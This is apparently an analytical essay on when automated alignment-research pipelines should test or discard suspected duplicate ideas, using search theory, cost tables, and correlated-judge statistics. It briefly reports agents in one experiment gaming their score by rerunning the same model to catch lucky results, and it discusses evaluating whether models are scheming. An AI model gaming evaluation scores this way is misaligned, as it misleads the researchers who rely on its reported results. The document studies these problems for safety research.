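A suspected duplicate is worth testing if *p* > *c*/*V*, where *p* is the probability that the idea is distinct, *c* is the cost of the test, and *V* is the expected value of testing a distinct idea. If a test costs $10 and testing a distinct idea is worth $100 on average, the team should test any suspected duplicate with more than a 10% chance of being distinct.

*V* counts only improvements on the best result so far, because a team that wants one good method gains nothing from a second-best one. Economists study this kind of search as Pandora's box problem, which Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) survey in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. A searcher pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and can keep only one prize. Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that the best strategy gives each box a reservation value σ, which solves

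c = E[max(v − σ, 0)]

where *v* is the prize and E means the expected value. If the searcher already holds a prize worth σ, opening the box would only just pay. The searcher opens the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops once the best prize in hand beats the reservation value of every unopened box.

In Weitzman's example, box A costs 15 to open and contains either 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and has a 20% chance of containing 240; otherwise it is empty. The searcher should open B first because it has the higher reservation value (140 against 70), even though A has the higher average prize. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that B only repeats an idea that has already failed. The chance of finding 240 falls to 10%, and B's reservation value falls to 40. The searcher should now open A first and then stop, because either prize in A is worth more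 than 40.

*V* usually falls during a search because the best result gets harder to beat as it improves. In the August alignment experiment by Chen and colleagues, most of the improvement came in the first quarter of a run. So a suspected duplicate may be worth testing on the first day but not on the second.

The rule is only approximate because Weitzman's solution assumes that the prizes are independent, and the results of related ideas are often correlated. Beyhaghi and Cai describe how much harder the problem becomes with correlated prizes.

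### Cheap and expensive tests

Testing was cheap in the August experiment. Training was limited to about 30 minutes on one GPU, and five agents scored roughly 150 methods in up to 48 hours, or at most 1.6 agent-hours per method. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour. If a GPU costs another $4 an hour and each agent uses one throughout, a test costs at most about $13.

Chen and colleagues also ran a larger search on a model with 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, worked for seven days, and the run scored 227 versions of the model. Each scored version averaged 71 GPU-hours and about nine agent-hours, which cost roughly $320 at the same prices, excluding the machines that did the scoring.

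An expensive test might use three days of agent time. It would cost $1,584 at the rate Wen and colleagues report for their April experiment, $22 an hour including computing.

The value of a distinct idea, *V*, is harder to estimate. If 2% of distinct ideas succeed, about the rate in the *DeepScientist* project, and a success is worth $100,000 to the team, then *V* is $2,000. The table shows the break-even probability for this value and for values ten times lower and higher.

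| Test | Cost | V = $200 | V = $2,000 | V = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 30 minutes of training | $13 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 72-billion-parameter model | $320 | Never worth testing | 16% | 1.6% |
| Three days of agent time | $1,584 | Never worth testing | 79% | 8% |

Nobody has measured *p* for machine-written research ideas above a similarity threshold of 0.8, but two results give rough reference points. In the AutoDiscovery project, people judged 9% of sampled pairs to be distinct even though a language model had approved merging them. The StructSim test by Yang and colleagues includes 64 cases where one variant kept the original's mechanism and the other kept only its implementation or supporting parts. An OpenAI embedding chose the wrong variant in 13 of them (20%), though the task was to rank product designs, not to merge research ideas.

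If *V* is $2,000, a suspected duplicate is worth $180 when *p* is 9% and $400 when *p* is 20%. Either value easily justifies a $13 test, but only the second justifies a $320 test, and neither justifies three days of agent time. A filter should therefore delete only near-exact copies when tests are cheap, but can be much stricter when they are expensive.

Even when a test is worth its cost, the team still has to decide when to run it. If agents or GPUs are scarce, the team should test an idea that is certainly distinct before one with a 20% chance of being distinct, other things being equal. It should put suspected duplicates at the back of the queue and test them if money and time remain.

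Light deduplication also tends to inflate the best score, a problem the rule leaves out. Every score includes some luck, so ten near-copies of a method have ten chances to score well by luck. If chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten identical runs will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Agents in the August experiment exploited this by rerunning the same model, which accounted for 26 of their 39 confirmed attempts at cheating. A team should average the scores of near-identical methods instead of taking the highest, and confirm the winner on new data.

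### Pilot tests

A small pilot can make an expensive idea worth pursuing. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of the box problem in which the searcher inspects each box in stages and can stop at any stage. The best strategy again uses reservation values and updates them after each stage.

Suppose *p* is 20% and the full test costs $1,584. The expected value is $400, so the team should skip the idea. But suppose a $50 pilot passes every idea that would succeed and 10% of the rest. About 10.4% of such ideas would go on to the full test, so the average cost would fall to about $214 and the idea would be worth pursuing. A pilot that often rejects good ideas would be less useful, so the team needs to know how well pilots predict full results.

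### Four designs

Deleting suspected duplicates is only one of the options. The table compares it with three others that researchers have used.

| Design | What a false merge costs | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete suspected duplicates | Nobody tests the idea | Only if the pipeline keeps deleted ideas and someone checks them |
| Keep ideas in clusters and sample across them | The idea waits longer for a test | Yes, until the budget runs out |
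| Let agents see what others have tried | An agent skips a new idea because it resembles an old one | Rarely, because the agent may never record the idea |
| Assign directions at the start | Two directions share one agent, so each gets less work | Yes, by splitting the assignment |

Deletion is less risky when the search can propose an idea again. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange et al.) divides programs into separate populations, or "islands", and compares each new program only with others on its island, so an approach that the filter rejects on one island can still survive on another. When a filter runs only once over a fixed pool, a deleted idea can't return, and under the any-earlier rule false merges become more likely as the pool grows.

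Clustering keeps every idea, but a long wait for testing can have the same effect as deletion. Suppose a pipeline wrongly groups a distinct idea with 19 others and tests one randomly chosen idea per cluster each round. The distinct idea will wait 10.5 rounds on average and has a 75% chance of still being untested after five. AIM, the system by Choi and colleagues, reduces this risk by regrouping the whole pool each round and sometimes deliberately choosing a low-ranked idea.

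A shared forum is useful only if its records are accurate. As in AIM, a mismatch between an idea and its code could make an untested idea look tested. In the August experiment, a second model rejected any method whose description differed from its code in an important way. This check protects the record of what agents ran, but it doesn't ensure that their conclusions are right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts another source's error more often when it already considers that error plausible. Agents that run the same model probably find many of the same errors plausible, so one agent's mistaken reason for giving up on a method could easily persuade the rest.

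Assigning directions prevents some duplication before agents write any ideas. If two of the nine agents in the April experiment had received the same direction under different names, the overlap could have wasted about $2,000 of agent time, a ninth of the total cost. Leaving a promising direction off the list is a more serious error, and no filter can correct it. Including one or two agents with no assigned direction would partly protect against this.

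The designs work well together. When tests need few resources and are scored automatically, a reasonable pipeline would assign broad directions, share results, delete only near-exact copies and cluster the rest. When tests need many resources, it would add a language-model check and a pilot before any full experiment. In both cases it should archive the ideas it removes, since text takes up very little storage.

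### When people must judge the result

On an outcome-gradable task, a team can run an idea it discarded as a duplicate and use the score to judge whether the merge was a mistake and how much was lost. If another team scores much higher, that also suggests the pool was missing something.

Much alignment research has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, discuss this problem for "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Examples include judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one, and judging whether a body of research is broad enough. A deduplication filter does something close to the second task when it selects which ideas to discard.

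On such tasks, no leaderboard shows that an idea was lost, and even if someone tests the idea later, reviewers may misjudge the result. A team therefore can't estimate *V* reliably, and the decision rule offers much less guidance.

Duplicates cause a different problem here, because people may count them as independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each suggesting that the next model is not scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they provide far less reassurance than they seem to.

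Suppose a team starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and each favourable result is twice as likely if it is not scheming. Favourable results from ten independent studies would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If the ten were duplicates of one study, the probability would fall only to 33%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in errors among language models that judged which of two answers was better. They summarise it as an effective number of independent judges:

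n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. If ten favourable studies were worth 3.5 independent ones, the probability of scheming in the example would be about 8%, eighty times the figure for full independence.

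Accurate judges can still make the same errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The evidence on whether to use judges from different developers is inconsistent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlated errors among models from the same developer, while Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation within developers as across them. Both found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. A panel of strong models may agree that two ideas are duplicates, or that a study is sound, for the same wrong reason. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure how often judges are wrong together.

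Text similarity is a poor guide to this kind of dependence, because two studies can use different methods and vocabulary but rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two are correlated, so comparing pairs would miss the dependence.

For finished studies, a team should keep the duplicates but record what they share, such as a dataset, a model, an assumption or the agent that wrote them. Studies that share a weakness should count as little more evidence than one study. A repeat is most useful when it changes the part that might be wrong, for instance by measuring deception differently.

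Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification", in which an agent periodically writes a few new studies that capture the main lessons of a large collection. A separate agent reads only these and tries to predict the original conclusions, and the compact version is judged by how accurate the predictions are. People would have much less to check, but a compact version could accurately reproduce the collection's wrong conclusions along with the right ones.

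### The case for optimism

Many alignment problems have useful scores, and automated research on them already works well. In the August experiment, the leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then had agents running Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agents tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the model trained on the best set scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated because the agents used the same audit to guide their search. Still, the best set had only about 2,400 examples, which suggests that a team can test many ideas with few resources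 even on a leading model.

Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no automatic score, because people could then train capable models using imperfect human judgments. They also report that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing those methods would have. If that remains true, human reviewers could keep up with more ideas.

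However, a method that raises the score on one benchmark may not help on others. The winning method from a team of agents improving its model on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score, but it made the model worse on a second benchmark and barely better on a third. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only during tasks that last for days. Testing for these would be slow and expensive, so the case for light deduplication would weaken as research shifted to such failures.

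Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mainly about inferring from such results that a new model is safe. The two positions are compatible, because agents can be very good at lowering a measured rate of deception while people remain unsure how much they can learn from that measurement about a more capable system.

### Auditing merged and discarded ideas

A team can replace the guesses in these examples with measurements from its own pipeline.

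1. Save every merge, with both texts, the similarity score and any language-model verdict.
2. Have experts label a random sample of merged pairs blind, as described earlier, and calculate the share that are distinct, both overall and for each range of similarity.
3. Test some of the discarded ideas that the experts consider distinct, along with a random sample of the ideas that the pipeline kept.

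Yang and colleagues' procedure is a good model for the labelling. Their engineers first sorted the existing ideas into groups, so they knew the pool before judging any idea. When they considered an idea redundant, they recorded which earlier idea it repeated and briefly explained why. Written reasons would show whether experts disagree about the ideas or about the definition of a duplicate.

Suppose experts label 200 merged pairs and find that 16 are distinct. The false-merge rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If *V* is $2,000, a $13 test breaks even when the probability that a pair is distinct is 0.6%. Even the low end of the estimate, about 4%, is far above that, so the team should loosen the filter for these tests. A $320 test breaks even at 16%, so deletion looks reasonable overall. But pairs just above the similarity threshold might be distinct 25% of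 the time, and those would still be worth testing. The team should therefore set the threshold using the false-merge rate within each similarity range rather than the overall average.

Testing discarded ideas shows whether they are as good as the ones the filter keeps. If 2% of distinct ideas succeed, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no successes, so finding none would be weak evidence that the discarded ideas are worse. The team would need 149 tests for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost about $1,900 with the cheap test and $236,000 with the expensive one. For expensive tests, comparing the average pilot scores of discarded and surviving ideas is more practical.

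The team should also test a few confirmed duplicates. Comparing the results for the same idea shows how much of a score is luck and how often a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed.

If people must judge the results, reviewers can read a mix of discarded and surviving ideas without knowing which are which. This can show whether the filter removes ideas that reviewers value, but not whether it removes good ideas that reviewers also overlook. For finished studies, the team can check whether its conclusion still holds when it counts all studies that share an assumption as one.
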